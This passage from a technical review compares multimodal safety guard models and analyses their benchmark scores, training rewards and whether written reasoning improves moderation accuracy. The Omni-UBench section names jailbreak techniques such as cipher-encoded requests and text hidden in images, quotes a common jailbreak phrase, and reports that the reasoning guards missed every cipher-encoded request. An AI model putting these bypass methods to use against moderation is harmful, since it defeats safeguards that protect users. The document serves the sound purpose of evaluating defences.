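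The averages below, calculated from their published scores, are given separately for the two kinds of taxonomy. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google.

| Task | Taxonomy | ProGuard-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting an unlisted risk (F1) | ProGuard's | 58.3 | 41.0 | 20.9 |
| | Others' | 65.4 | 44.4 | 30.5 |
| Naming it (0–100) | ProGuard's | 26.1 | 0.0 | 6.8 |
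| | Others' | 17.8 | 2.6 | 17.6 |
| Choosing a listed category (accuracy, %) | ProGuard's | 74.3 | 40.8 | 49.7 |
| | Others' | 53.5 | 57.1 | 65.9 |

ProGuard clearly leads on detection, even with taxonomies it was not trained on. The general models tended to force unlisted harms into the remaining categories. But ProGuard's F1 of 65.4 is less impressive than it looks, because a guard that always answered "unlisted" would score 66.7 if half the harmful samples belonged to removed categories. The actual share depends on which categories were randomly removed, and Yu and colleagues do not report it.

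ProGuard and Gemini are about equally good at naming categories from other projects' taxonomies, so nearly all of ProGuard's advantage in naming comes from the taxonomy whose synonyms it was rewarded for matching. Gemini and GPT-4o-mini weren't trained to match those synonyms, so a sensible name may score poorly because they worded it differently. Gemini also did better at choosing a listed category from other projects' taxonomies.

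The *ProGuard* abstract claims gains of 52.6% in detecting unlisted risks and 64.8% in describing them, without naming a baseline. The project page repeats both figures. The 64.8% matches a comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose average naming score over all seven sets is 12.96, against 21.36 for ProGuard. The origin of the 52.6% is unclear. ProGuard's average F1 is 62.33, which is 45% higher than GPT-4o-mini's 42.98, and averaging the seven separate gains gives 51%. The gain over Gemini is 136%. The project page also describes ProGuard's naming more modestly, as approaching that of closed models.

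Yu and colleagues call the unlisted risks "out-of-distribution", a term for inputs unlike the training data, but they removed the categories only from the guard's instruction, not from its training. ProGuard had seen harmful samples from across its own taxonomy, and the other taxonomies mostly cover familiar harms such as hate, violence and self-harm. The test shows that the guard can often notice when a risk is missing from the list it is given. A stronger test of new risks would leave every example of some category out of training.

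Naming a topic is also easier than judging harm. In another published output, a user shows a photo of dogs with a rusted cage and asks what unethical confinement practices it might imply. ProGuard, given no categories, marks the request harmful and names it "Animal Cruelty". The name fits the subject of the photo, but the user may be worried about the dogs. Training on BeaverTails-V, where every request counts as harmful, could have encouraged this mistake.

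### Three routes to a reasoning guard

Yu and colleagues also compared their method with two alternatives. All three end with reinforcement learning on the team's moderation data but differ in what comes before it.

| Starting point | Average length of chain |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no further preparation | 52 tokens |
| VLAA-Thinker, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B already trained to reason | 66 tokens |
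| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after SFT on 2,000 explanations by GPT-4o | 114 tokens |

Each model did better on some of the five tasks tested and worse on others. The model trained only with reinforcement learning was about as accurate as the one that had learned from GPT-4o, and its reasoning chains were less than half as long.

This is good evidence that a guard can learn to write a reasoning chain and reach competitive verdicts without copying explanations. It is weaker evidence against training on explanations in general. The SFT version was trained on only 2,000 explanations, compared with more than 120,000 for GuardReasoner-VL, and GPT-4o was again given the correct answer before writing them. A larger set, or one from a teacher that had to reach the verdict itself, might have helped more. The comparison also has no label-only version, so it cannot show whether the 52 tokens of reasoning improve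 the verdict at all.

### GuardReasoner-Omni's return to written explanations

Zhu and colleagues went back to SFT followed by reinforcement learning for GuardReasoner-Omni. The first version of their paper, from February 2026, covered text, images and video with models of 2 and 4 billion parameters. A May version added audio, enlarged the corpus from 148,000 to 181,000 samples, and switched to Qwen2.5-Omni models of 3 and 7 billion parameters.

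Video and audio can contain harms that a still image or a transcript can miss. A video may show how to assemble a dangerous device even though no single frame looks alarming, and a transcript loses a hostile tone of voice. But the guard receives a reduced version of the video. Zhu and colleagues sample one frame per second, up to 128 frames, and limit each frame to about 50,000 pixels, compared with 1.6 million for a still image. The guard could therefore miss brief events and small print.

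The auditing language model checks whether each teacher explanation supports the known label and stays faithful to the input. Samples that still fail the format and label checks after three attempts are discarded. The prompt for harmful samples tells the teacher to find as many harmful elements as possible but includes no instruction to consider innocent readings, so the explanations may teach the guard to look for evidence of harm more thoroughly than evidence against it.

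The two versions of the paper treat length in opposite ways during reinforcement learning. In the first, an "error-driven exploration reward" was meant to encourage deeper deliberation on difficult inputs. The later version instead has the length penalty on fully correct outputs:

$$R = \mathbb{I}_{\text{format}} \times (R_{\text{acc}} - R_{\text{con}})$$

$$R_{\text{con}} = \begin{cases} 0.4\,\tanh\!\left(\dfrac{\max(0,\, L - 250)}{250}\right) & \text{if } R_{\text{acc}} = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

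Here *R*-acc gives half a point for each correct label, and *L* is the output length in tokens. The tanh function rises from 0 towards 1, so the penalty never exceeds 0.4.

| Output | 250 tokens | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels right | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| One label right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Neither right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A fully correct output always scores higher than a partly correct one, regardless of length. This avoids the reversal that GuardReasoner-VL's reward allowed. Liu and colleagues dropped the KL penalty, while Zhu and colleagues include it in their printed objective but turn it off in their training settings.

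The main results of the later version are average F1 scores. Qwen3-Omni, a general model with 30 billion parameters, answered without written reasoning.

| Input | GuardReasoner-Omni 3B | GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | GuardReasoner-VL 7B | Qwen3-Omni 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts: text | 83.8 | 82.0 | 80.0 | 76.9 |
| Prompts: images, with or without text | 91.9 | 92.4 | 76.1 | 47.4 |
| Prompts: video, with or without text | 77.7 | 81.2 | 69.0 | 45.4 |
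| Prompts: audio, with or without text | 85.9 | 86.0 | – | 83.6 |
| Responses: text | 75.3 | 75.0 | 75.8 | 68.8 |
| Responses: text and image | 70.4 | 70.6 | 63.4 | 63.3 |

The large gain on images comes mostly from text-image pairs. The average weights each test set by its size, and nearly half the samples come from SPA-VL, a dataset that Zhu and colleagues also used for training. On SPA-VL, their 7-billion-parameter guard scored 99.6, compared with 77.4 for GuardReasoner-VL. On HoliSafe, another set of pairs, it scored 92.6, compared with 74.4. HoliSafe is not among the listed training sources, so that gain is better evidence of progress. On the three sets of images without text, the differences were +1.0, +5.7 and −2.6 points.

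The video scores partly reflect what the models had learned to count as harmful. GuardReasoner-Omni, which had trained on the surveillance footage in UCF-Crime, scored 89.9 on that set, while Qwen3-Omni scored 0. The models were instructed to judge whether the user's request was harmful, and a model without special training may not treat footage of a robbery as a request. SafeWatch, a specialist video guard, was still more accurate than GuardReasoner-Omni on two of the three video-only sets. On MuTox, a test of toxic speech, the 7-billion-parameter guard scored only 45.4, although it was close to perfect on two other audio tests.

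The first version of the paper included an ablation that compared the guard before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | F1 after SFT | F1 after reinforcement learning | Tokens after SFT | Tokens after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 81.35 | 82.25 | 192 | 210 |
| 4B | 81.16 | 81.67 | 187 | 197 |

Accuracy and the length of the reasoning chains both rose with the exploration reward, which Zhu and colleagues take as strong evidence that the reward led to deeper reasoning. But accuracy rose by less than one point, and the longer chains may not have caused the gains. SFT had already made the guard nearly as accurate before reinforcement learning refined it. The ablation doesn't include a guard trained by reinforcement learning alone, so it can't show how much of that accuracy required written explanations.

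## How much more accurate are reasoning guards?

Papers on reasoning guards usually compare them with other guards by average F1 over many test sets. The most prominent figure for images and text is the 19.27% lead over the runner-up that Liu and colleagues claim in the abstract of GuardReasoner-VL. The importance of that lead depends on which model came second and what the test sets contain.

### The 19.27-point claim

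Liu and colleagues tested their guard on eight sets of prompts and six sets of responses. They averaged the F1 scores for each task, giving larger sets more weight. The runner-up was Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct 7B, a general VLM that they prompted to act as a moderator.

| Model | Prompts | Responses | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 79.07 | 77.58 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, prompted | 56.53 | 61.58 | 59.1 |
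| Llama Guard 3 Vision 11B | 48.03 | 54.01 | 51.0 |
| Azure Content Safety API | 44.95 | 42.96 | 44.0 |

The two highest mean F1 scores before rounding are 78.325 and 59.055. They differ by 19.27, so the claim refers to F1 points. Relative to the runner-up's score, the gain is 33%.

Liu and colleagues made GuardReasoner-VL 7B by training Qwen2.5-VL 7B, so the comparison between the two shows the combined gain from more than 120,000 labelled moderation examples, two stages of training and writing out the reasoning. A label-only guard trained on the same examples would probably have gained many of those points too.

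The scores on individual test sets suggest that some of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The untrained model already scored 100 on SimpleSafetyTests and 91.61 on HarmBench, two sets that contain only harmful requests. On ToxicChat, which mixes harmful and harmless messages, it scored 40.99, against 76.51 for GuardReasoner-VL. A model that flags too much would produce this pattern, because false alarms cannot lower its score on a set with no harmless inputs. Training may have mainly taught the guard not to flag harmless messages, which a label-only guard can also learn. Separate figures for precision and recall would show whether this is what happened.

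### Text, images and pairs

Most of the samples behind the headline contain no image.

| Input | Share of samples | GuardReasoner-VL 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Llama Guard 3 Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts: text | 52% | 79.88 | 58.04 | 67.24 |
| Prompts: image | 24% | 70.84 | 43.88 | 0.48 |
| Prompts: text and image | 24% | 85.60 | 66.02 | 54.86 |
| Responses: text | 70% | 79.42 | 62.25 | 59.28 |
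| Responses: text and image | 30% | 73.22 | 60.00 | 41.43 |

On text, GuardReasoner-VL leads the prompted model by 22 points for prompts and 17 for responses, but its lead over specialised text guards is far smaller. WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter label-only guard, scored 77.99 on the same prompts and 77.95 on the same responses, within two points of GuardReasoner-VL on both. The earlier text-only GuardReasoner 8B did slightly better than GuardReasoner-VL, with 81.09 and 81.22. These text guards look weak in the overall averages only because Liu and colleagues scored them zero on every set with images, which they cannot read. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) also describes 2-billion-parameter label-only guards that come within a point of GuardReasoner-VL 3B on text prompts.

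Liu and colleagues measured the image score on a single test set, HarmImageTest, which is the 20% of their image pool that they held back from training. Their guard was trained on thousands of memes and photographs from the same collections, labeled to the same standards, while the other models were not.

Llama Guard 3 Vision's F1 score of 0.48 on this set is weak evidence about label-only guards in general, because Meta built the model for conversations about images, not for images alone. An F1 this close to zero means that it caught almost none of the harmful images, so it appears to have passed nearly everything.

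Without the image set, the overall lead is still 18.6 points, so that set does not account for the headline figure. Leaving it out raises GuardReasoner-VL's prompt average to 81.7 and Qwen2.5-VL's to 60.6. Llama Guard 3 Vision's rises much further, from 48.0 to 63.3, which puts it ahead of Qwen2.5-VL on prompts.

The scores on text-image pairs come from SPA-VL, the dataset that also supplied all the pairs for training. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, a paper that introduces a larger dataset for training guards, compare the labels of existing datasets and describe SPA-VL's requests as "harmful by construction". If every request in the test counts as harmful, no guard can raise a false alarm there. Precision is then always 1, and F1 depends only on recall:

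$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{recall}}{1 + \text{recall}}$$

On that assumption, GuardReasoner-VL caught 75% of the harmful requests (a score of 85.60) and Qwen2.5-VL caught 49% (66.02). A guard that flagged every request would score 100.

This possibility also affects how to read GuardReasoner-Omni's score of 99.6 on SPA-VL requests. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) reports similar scores on 7,000 SPA-VL items: 99.29 for GuardReasoner-Omni and 100.00 for PerceptGuard, the guard it introduces. Scores this high could come from very good judgement or from flagging any request that resembles SPA-VL. Only a test on harmless requests in a similar style could distinguish these explanations. SPA-VL's responses are a harder test, and GuardReasoner-Omni scored about 70 on them.

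### ProGuard's tests on BeaverTails-V

Yu and colleagues tested ProGuard, GuardReasoner-VL and several other models on different benchmarks. The text-image pairs come from BeaverTails-V, which was part of ProGuard's training data but is not among GuardReasoner-VL's listed sources. Llama Guard 4 is Meta's label-only successor to Llama Guard 3 Vision.

| Input | ProGuard 7B | GuardReasoner-VL 7B | Llama Guard 3 Vision | Llama Guard 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
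|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts: text | 89.98 | 89.81 | 85.66 | 85.39 | 89.82 | 90.99 |
| Prompts: image (LlavaGuard) | 74.34 | 70.41 | 0.00 | 55.04 | 73.68 | 75.20 |
| Prompts: text and image (BeaverTails-V) | 88.36 | 80.45 | 41.93 | 44.53 | 76.03 | 75.33 |
| Responses: text | 81.29 | 82.61 | 71.88 | 74.45 | 81.27 | 73.60 |
| Responses: text and image (BeaverTails-V) | 83.10 | 66.13 | 66.62 | 62.80 | 77.85 | 63.50 |

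These scores are on a different scale from those of Liu and colleagues, even where the benchmark has the same name. GuardReasoner-VL 7B scores 95.32 on ToxicChat here and 76.51 in its own paper. Yu and colleagues may have averaged the F1 of the harmful and harmless classes, which would raise scores on a set where most messages are harmless. It is safer to compare models within the table than between the two papers.

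GuardReasoner-VL beat Llama Guard 3 Vision by 32 points on SPA-VL responses but trailed it by half a point on responses from BeaverTails-V, which its developers had not used for training. Much of its apparent advantage in judging answers about images may therefore have come from familiarity with SPA-VL. Its advantage on prompts persisted on data outside its listed training sources. It was far ahead of both Llama Guards on BeaverTails-V requests and beat Llama Guard 4 by 15 points on the LlavaGuard images.

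ProGuard's 83.10 on the responses raises the opposite problem, because Yu and colleagues trained the guard on BeaverTails-V. All of that dataset's requests are harmful, so they took the harmless training pairs from LLaVA-CC3M, and the guard may have learned to tell the two datasets apart by style. This shortcut might also work on the test, depending on where the test's harmless examples come from, but they identify the test only as BeaverTails-V.

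For responses, the test doesn't need a second source. According to the comparison in *SafeAtlas-VL*, BeaverTails-V labels each response separately, so a harmful request can have a safe answer, such as a refusal. If the safe and unsafe examples are both chosen using these labels, a guard can't tell them apart by their source and has to judge the answers. ProGuard would still have an advantage because it has learned how BeaverTails-V's annotators separate safe from unsafe responses. If the test also includes LLaVA-CC3M pairs, some of its harmless examples would be easy for ProGuard in particular.

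The prompt test is more doubtful. If it contains only BeaverTails-V requests, it has no harmless class, and a guard that flags everything would score 100. By the formula above, ProGuard's 88.36 would then correspond to a recall of 79%, GuardReasoner-VL's 80.45 to 67%, and Llama Guard 3 Vision's 41.93 to 27%. If the harmless requests come from LLaVA-CC3M, a guard could tell them from the harmful ones by source alone. Neither design would measure how ProGuard treats an innocent question written in the style of BeaverTails-V.

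Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model with no special training for this test, scored 77.85 on the responses, 12 points more than GuardReasoner-VL and 5 fewer than ProGuard. This table doesn't include the untrained Qwen2.5-VL 7B, so it doesn't show how much Yu and colleagues' training added.

Another way to raise accuracy is to train on more data. *SafeAtlas-VL* also presents an 8-billion-parameter guard that writes a safety level and a category without reasoning. Its developers trained it on 1.5 million labelled examples and report an F1 about 4% above the best earlier result. However, they labelled the requests and responses by combining verdicts from three models, including the reasoning guard GuardReasoner-VL 7B, so the new guard may have learned some of that guard's judgements. They used validation data from BeaverTails-V and SPA-VL to decide how to convert the three verdicts into safety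 levels.

### Omni-UBench

The tests above mostly measure how well guards separate harmful from harmless inputs in collections that safety researchers built, but a guard in a real product mainly sees ordinary questions. In *Omni-UBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) test both situations. They gathered 183,977 samples, about 22% of them harmless, from existing datasets of text, images, audio and video, and mapped the existing labels to ten risk categories. Where labels were missing or conflicted, several language models voted, and the researchers corrected by hand the samples with low agreement.

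The benchmark has five parts, grouped under three headings:

- **Safety** covers ordinary harmful requests and jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around a model's safety measures. There are 22 kinds of jailbreak, such as hiding a request in a cipher or writing it inside an image.
- **Utility** is the share of ordinary questions that a guard lets through. The questions come from general tests of knowledge and of image, voice and video understanding.
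- **Reliability** covers two kinds of misleading harmless input. One pairs an ordinary picture, recording or video with a phrase common in jailbreaks, such as "List steps in detail to perform this activity." The other replaces content with a blank image, silence or a meaningless word.

Wang and colleagues score each heading from 0 to 100. The balanced score is the geometric mean of the three:

$$S_{\text{balanced}} = (S_{\text{safety}} \times S_{\text{utility}} \times S_{\text{reliability}})^{1/3}$$

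A low score on one heading lowers this mean more than it would lower an ordinary average, so a guard cannot score well by flagging everything.

The benchmark includes two reasoning guards, OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni, each at 3 and 7 billion parameters. It excludes GuardReasoner-VL and ProGuard because it is for models that also take audio and video. Both included guards were trained from Qwen2.5-Omni, so they can be compared with the original model and with a label-only guard that Wang and colleagues trained from it on about 9,400 examples. The table lists the 7-billion-parameter versions first. Some of the balanced scores come from applying the formula to the published scores for each part.

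| Model | Ordinary harm | Jailbreaks | Utility | Jailbreak phrases | Blank inputs | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 90.1 | 80.3 | 73.5 | 50.0 | 99.6 | 77.7 |
| OmniGuard 7B | 73.6 | 60.6 | 97.0 | 95.7 | 99.6 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, untrained | 77.9 | 70.0 | 94.8 | 65.7 | 79.1 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, label-only training | 79.4 | 95.4 | 96.8 | 30.7 | 80.6 | 77.8 |
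| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 79.3 | 67.7 | 94.0 | 81.7 | 95.4 | 84.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.9 | 88.2 | 93.0 | 63.0 | 100 | 87.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 85.6 | 84.9 | 98.5 | 85.0 | 100 | 91.9 |

The two reasoning guards make opposite mistakes. GuardReasoner-Omni 7B has the highest score of any tested model on ordinary harm, but it wrongly flagged 21% of ordinary questions about images, 37% of voice questions and 47% of video questions. The untrained Qwen2.5-Omni 7B flagged 3% to 5% of the same questions. Training on surveillance footage of crimes may have made the guard more likely to flag video in general, although the benchmark doesn't test that explanation.

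OmniGuard 7B passes nearly all harmless inputs but misses more harmful ones than GuardReasoner-Omni. On MM-SafetyBench, a set of visual jailbreaks, OmniGuard caught 35% and GuardReasoner-Omni caught 93%, while their shared base model caught 65% before guard training. Both guards write out their reasoning, so that alone cannot explain the difference between them. Their training data and rewards are more likely causes.

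VLGuard contains both harmful and harmless text-image inputs. On this set, OmniGuard 7B had an F1 score of 0.58. GuardReasoner-Omni 7B scored 0.78, although its training data included examples from VLGuard. Both reasoning guards were less accurate after moderation training than the model they started from, which scored 0.88. The label-only version scored 0.86.

The test conditions may have put the reasoning guards at a disadvantage, however. Wang and colleagues gave every model the same instruction, which asks for a verdict and a category in a fixed format but does not ask for reasoning. GuardReasoner-Omni's developers trained it to write its reasoning first and then label the request and the response. An unfamiliar instruction could lower its accuracy or stop it from reasoning. The results are therefore good evidence of how these guards perform as replacements under a shared instruction,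 but weaker evidence of how accurate they are with the instructions they learned. The benchmark also covers only users' requests, so it doesn't measure how well the guards judge responses.

Other features of the benchmark favour GuardReasoner-Omni. Zhu and colleagues list VLSBench among their training sources, and Omni-UBench uses all 2,241 of its samples, so any VLSBench sample the guard trained on is also in the test. The guard caught every harmful input in that dataset. It also trained on data from SafeWatch and Video-SafetyBench, the only two video sources in the score for ordinary harm, and scored almost perfectly on both. On Omni-SafetyBench videos without text, which it had not seen, it caught 8%, compared with 38% for the untrained model. The high scores on familiar videos are therefore weak evidence of how the guard would handle new ones.

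Reasoning guards did well on blank inputs. When a blank picture replaced the image, both reasoning guards flagged none or almost none of the inputs, while the untrained 7-billion-parameter model flagged 68% and the label-only version flagged 77%. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the guards base their verdicts on the content. Gemini 2.5 Flash and MiMo-V2.5 also flagged none of the blank inputs without guard training, so the result doesn't require a specialised reasoning guard. The test is also much easier than one that requires understanding a real picture. GuardReasoner-Omni flagged 74% of the ordinary pictures that came with a jailbreak phrase, which suggests that the wording still influenced it heavily.

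Accuracy on jailbreaks varies with how the harmful request is disguised. Both reasoning guards, at both sizes, missed every harmful request in CipherChat, where requests are written in a code such as Morse. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught all of them and MiMo-V2.5 caught 99%. The label-only version of Qwen2.5-Omni 7B caught 75%, but its training had included other jailbreaks. Models also did badly on compositional harm, catching an average of 39% of the cases in one test set.

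The balanced score gives equal weight to safety, utility and reliability, which may not match an operator's priorities. A service that sends every flagged message to a human reviewer might accept GuardReasoner-Omni's false alarms to catch more harm. But a service that automatically blocks flagged messages would block nearly half of its ordinary video questions if they resembled those in the test.

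### Comparisons with general models

Zhu and colleagues earlier reported an average prompt F1 of 86.39 for GuardReasoner-Omni 7B and 62.76 for Qwen3-Omni 30B, a general model. Omni-UBench reverses that order, with balanced scores of 77.7 for GuardReasoner-Omni and 84.9 for Qwen3-Omni, because it also counts how often each model interferes with harmless inputs. GuardReasoner-Omni still catches more harmful ones. The earlier average also included two sets of crime footage on which Qwen3-Omni scored almost zero. On the SafeWatch videos in Omni-UBench, under a different instruction, Qwen3-Omni scored 0.85.

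The claim in *OmniGuard* that its 7-billion-parameter guard consistently outperforms general models also needs revising. The guard beats Qwen3-Omni 30B by about a point on the balanced score, but it trails Gemini 2.5 Flash by 1.6 points and MiMo-V2.5 by 5.9, and both of those models catch far more harmful inputs. MiMo-V2.5, a 2026 model from Xiaomi with 311 billion parameters, has the highest balanced score in the benchmark. It is more than 40 times the size of these guards, so it isn't a practical substitute where an operator has to check every message cheaply.

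Yu and colleagues described ProGuard as comparable to large closed models based on its results against Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini. Omni-UBench does not test ProGuard, so it can't overturn those results, but it does show that matching GPT-4o-mini no longer means matching the best general models at moderation. GPT-4o-mini's balanced score is about 81, calculated without the audio and video tests, well below MiMo-V2.5's 91.9.

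The only Google and OpenAI models in Omni-UBench are Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, both small, older systems. Omni-UBench also leaves out the commercial moderation services that Liu and colleagues tested in 2025. GuardReasoner-VL's large lead over OpenAI's and Azure's services therefore applies to the versions available then, and Omni-UBench does not retest it.

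## Is it the written reasoning that produces the gain?

GuardReasoner-VL's lead of 19.27 points combines the effects of labelled data, two stages of training and written reasoning. To isolate the effect of the reasoning, researchers can train two guards from the same base model on the same inputs and labels, but include the written reasoning for only one of them. Na (2026) calls this a same-base comparison in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*.

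Leaving out the chain changes two things. The label-only guard learns nothing from written explanations during training, and it writes none when it judges an input. A further guard, which trains on chains but gives its label directly, can separate the two effects. If the first subscript of *F* stands for what a guard learned to write, and the second for what it writes in use, the total gain in F1 splits as follows:

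$$F_{\text{chain, chain}} - F_{\text{label, label}} = \underbrace{(F_{\text{chain, chain}} - F_{\text{chain, label}})}_{\text{writing the chain}} + \underbrace{(F_{\text{chain, label}} - F_{\text{label, label}})}_{\text{training on chains}}$$

If most of the gain comes from training on reasoning chains rather than from writing one before each verdict, an operator can keep most of the gain without waiting for the guard to write a chain.

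### Same-base tests

Liu and colleagues' ablation compared fine-tuning with and without reasoning chains on images and text. Fine-tuning with chains did better on both prompts and responses at both model sizes. This is direct evidence that the chains helped, but it covers only the supervised stage. They didn't apply reinforcement learning to the version trained without chains, although a reward for correct labels would work for it too. The ablation therefore can't show how much of the finished guard's accuracy depends on reasoning. It also can't separate the effect of writing chains from the effect of training on them.

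Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) at NVIDIA ran a more detailed test on text in *Safety Through Reasoning*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on WildGuardMix, a set of labelled prompts and responses, with and without reasoning chains generated by DeepSeek-R1. As with GuardReasoner-VL's corpus, the model that generated the chains was given the correct labels first.

| Test | Label-only | With chain | Difference |
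|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation, prompts | 72.4 | 79.3 | +6.9 |
| XSTest, responses | 87.9 | 93.8 | +5.9 |
| WildGuard, responses | 77.1 | 78.5 | +1.4 |
| ToxicChat, prompts | 71.7 | 72.5 | +0.8 |
| WildGuard, prompts | 88.5 | 88.2 | −0.3 |
| Aegis 2.0, prompts | 84.2 | 83.8 | −0.4 |
| SimpleSafetyTests, prompts | 100.0 | 99.0 | −1.0 |
| JailbreakBench, responses | 86.1 | 85.0 | −1.1 |
| Aegis 2.0, responses | 81.2 | 77.0 | −4.2 |
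| Average | 83.2 | 84.1 | +0.9 |

The whole gain comes from two test sets, OpenAI Moderation and XSTest, which Sreedhar and colleagues describe as harder, adversarial benchmarks. On the other seven, the reasoning guard was 0.7 points worse on average. XSTest includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, so a guard can't judge them by their wording alone.

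The average gain is not much larger than the variation between training runs. When the team trained four reasoning guards on different random subsets of 5,000 samples, their average scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A repeat with Gemma-3-4B, a smaller model from Google, gave a larger average gain, from 80.7 to 83.0. The score on OpenAI Moderation again rose a lot, by 10.1 points, but the XSTest score rose by only 0.8. The benefit on OpenAI Moderation is therefore better supported than the one on XSTest.

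Na, by contrast, found no gain from the written reasoning in a smaller model. He fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, which has 1.24 billion parameters, on the 127,465 text examples used for the original GuardReasoner. He trained one version to write the reasoning chain and then the labels, and another to write only the labels. Both versions used the same data, optimizer and training schedule, and he trained each three times. The average F1 was 81.35 with the chain and 81.42 without it.

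| Base model | Study | Label-only | With chain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sreedhar and colleagues | 83.2 | 84.1 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Sreedhar and colleagues | 80.7 | 83.0 | +2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Na | 81.42 | 81.35 | −0.07 |
| T5-base | Na | 80.02 | 72.97 | −7.05 |

The two studies average over different test sets, so the scores are comparable only within a row. Na gives little weight to the large loss on T5-base, an older model with 220 million parameters. He suspects the loss comes from exposure bias, in which a model trained on correct text makes mistakes when it has to continue its own imperfect text.

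The Llama results conflict less than they seem. Na reports a standard deviation of at most 0.4 across runs. If both versions varied that much, a 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 0.9 points in each direction. His experiment is good evidence against a large benefit at this size, but only weak evidence against a gain as small as the 0.9 points on the 8-billion-parameter model.

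Na's training schedule may also have favoured the label-only version, because a few label tokens are easier to learn in one pass over the data than several hundred tokens of reasoning. Na trained both versions for a single pass, while GuardReasoner-VL had three during supervised fine-tuning. However, the released GuardReasoner-1B, which had more training and writes out its reasoning, scored 82.05 in Na's evaluation, only 0.63 points above his label-only version.

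Na's conclusion extends the finding to guards with 3 billion parameters, but he did not train a label-only guard of that size. He compared GuardReasoner-3B, which scored 82.50, with the label-only LeanGuard, which scored 82.90. LeanGuard has only 395 million parameters and uses ModernBERT, a newer type of model that reads the whole input at once and feeds three small classifiers. Because the two guards also differ in size and model type, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the written reasoning.

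LeanGuard shows that a small label-only guard can match reasoning guards on common text benchmarks. It still scored 81.43 when trained on only a quarter of the data, and 80.56 when Na deliberately corrupted 30% of its training labels. He did not train a reasoning guard on the corrupted labels, so the second result doesn't show which type is more robust to labelling errors.

Larger label-only guards also do well on text. In a comparison by Zhu and colleagues, the label-only Qwen3Guard 4B scored 84.33 on prompts under a loose reading of its labels and 76.36 under a strict one, against 80.03 for GuardReasoner-VL 7B. On responses, Qwen3Guard scored higher under both readings, with 76.07 and 78.47 against 75.83. The guards had different base models and training data, however, so written reasoning might still have improved Qwen3Guard.

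Even the largest gain in these controlled tests, 2.3 points, is small compared with GuardReasoner-VL's main reported lead. But the tests with published effect sizes cover only text, where the best label-only guards already performed nearly as well as reasoning guards, and there is more room for improvement on images.

### A single-pass guard for images and text

Na examined this question for images in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, which presents a label-only guard called ResponseGuard. He trained it on the inputs and labels from GuardReasoner-VL's corpus, without the reasoning chains.

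ResponseGuard starts from a 2-billion-parameter VLM designed to turn its input into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the content. The model reads the request, the response and any image in one pass, and the guard takes the vector *h* at the last token as a summary of all three. It then compares *h* with six reference vectors that it learned in training, two for safe content and four for harmful content. For each class *c*, with *K* references *r*, the score is

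$$z_c = \log\left(\frac{1}{K_c}\sum_{k=1}^{K_c} \exp\left(\frac{\cos(h, r_k^c)}{\beta}\right)\right)$$

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, from −1 to 1, and *β* is 0.2. The probability of harm is

$$p = \sigma(z_{\text{harm}} - z_{\text{safe}})$$

where *σ* converts any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Dividing by a small *β* before taking the exponential gives the closest reference most of the weight. Suppose a response has similarities of 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 to the harmful references, and 0.3 and 0.1 to the safe ones. The formula gives an 83% probability of harm. If the guard averaged the similarities within each class before dividing by *β*, the probability would be 59%. One close match can therefore identify a harmful response, so different references can cover different kinds of harm without category labels in training.

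On the benchmarks Liu and colleagues used, ResponseGuard did slightly better than the 3-billion-parameter reasoning guard on responses but worse on prompts. Eco is the version with shorter reasoning chains.

| Input | ResponseGuard 2B | GuardReasoner-VL 3B | GuardReasoner-VL-Eco 3B | GuardReasoner-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses: text | 79.71 | 78.83 | 79.31 | 79.42 |
| Responses: text and image | 71.60 | 71.19 | 72.01 | 73.22 |
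| Responses: all | 77.31 | 76.56 | 77.14 | 77.58 |
| Prompts: text | 77.76 | 78.74 | 78.43 | 79.88 |
| Prompts: image | 65.52 | 70.93 | 66.79 | 70.84 |
| Prompts: text and image | 82.41 | 86.47 | 85.82 | 85.60 |
| Prompts: all | 75.91 | 78.71 | 77.39 | 79.07 |

On responses, ResponseGuard leads the 3-billion-parameter guard by 0.75 points and that guard's Eco version by 0.17, but it trails the 7-billion-parameter guard, which Na's paper leaves out of the comparison, by 0.27. ResponseGuard's lead also depends on Safe RLHF and BeaverTails, the two largest text sets, which carry the most weight in the average. The 3-billion-parameter guard did better on the three smaller sets. Margins this small suggest that the guards are about equally accurate on responses.

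That is still a notable result for a smaller guard that writes nothing, but it doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning. ResponseGuard has a newer base model than GuardReasoner-VL, and Na trained it as a classifier instead of a text generator. Either difference could have made up for the missing reasoning. Na acknowledges that the comparison is not a controlled ablation.

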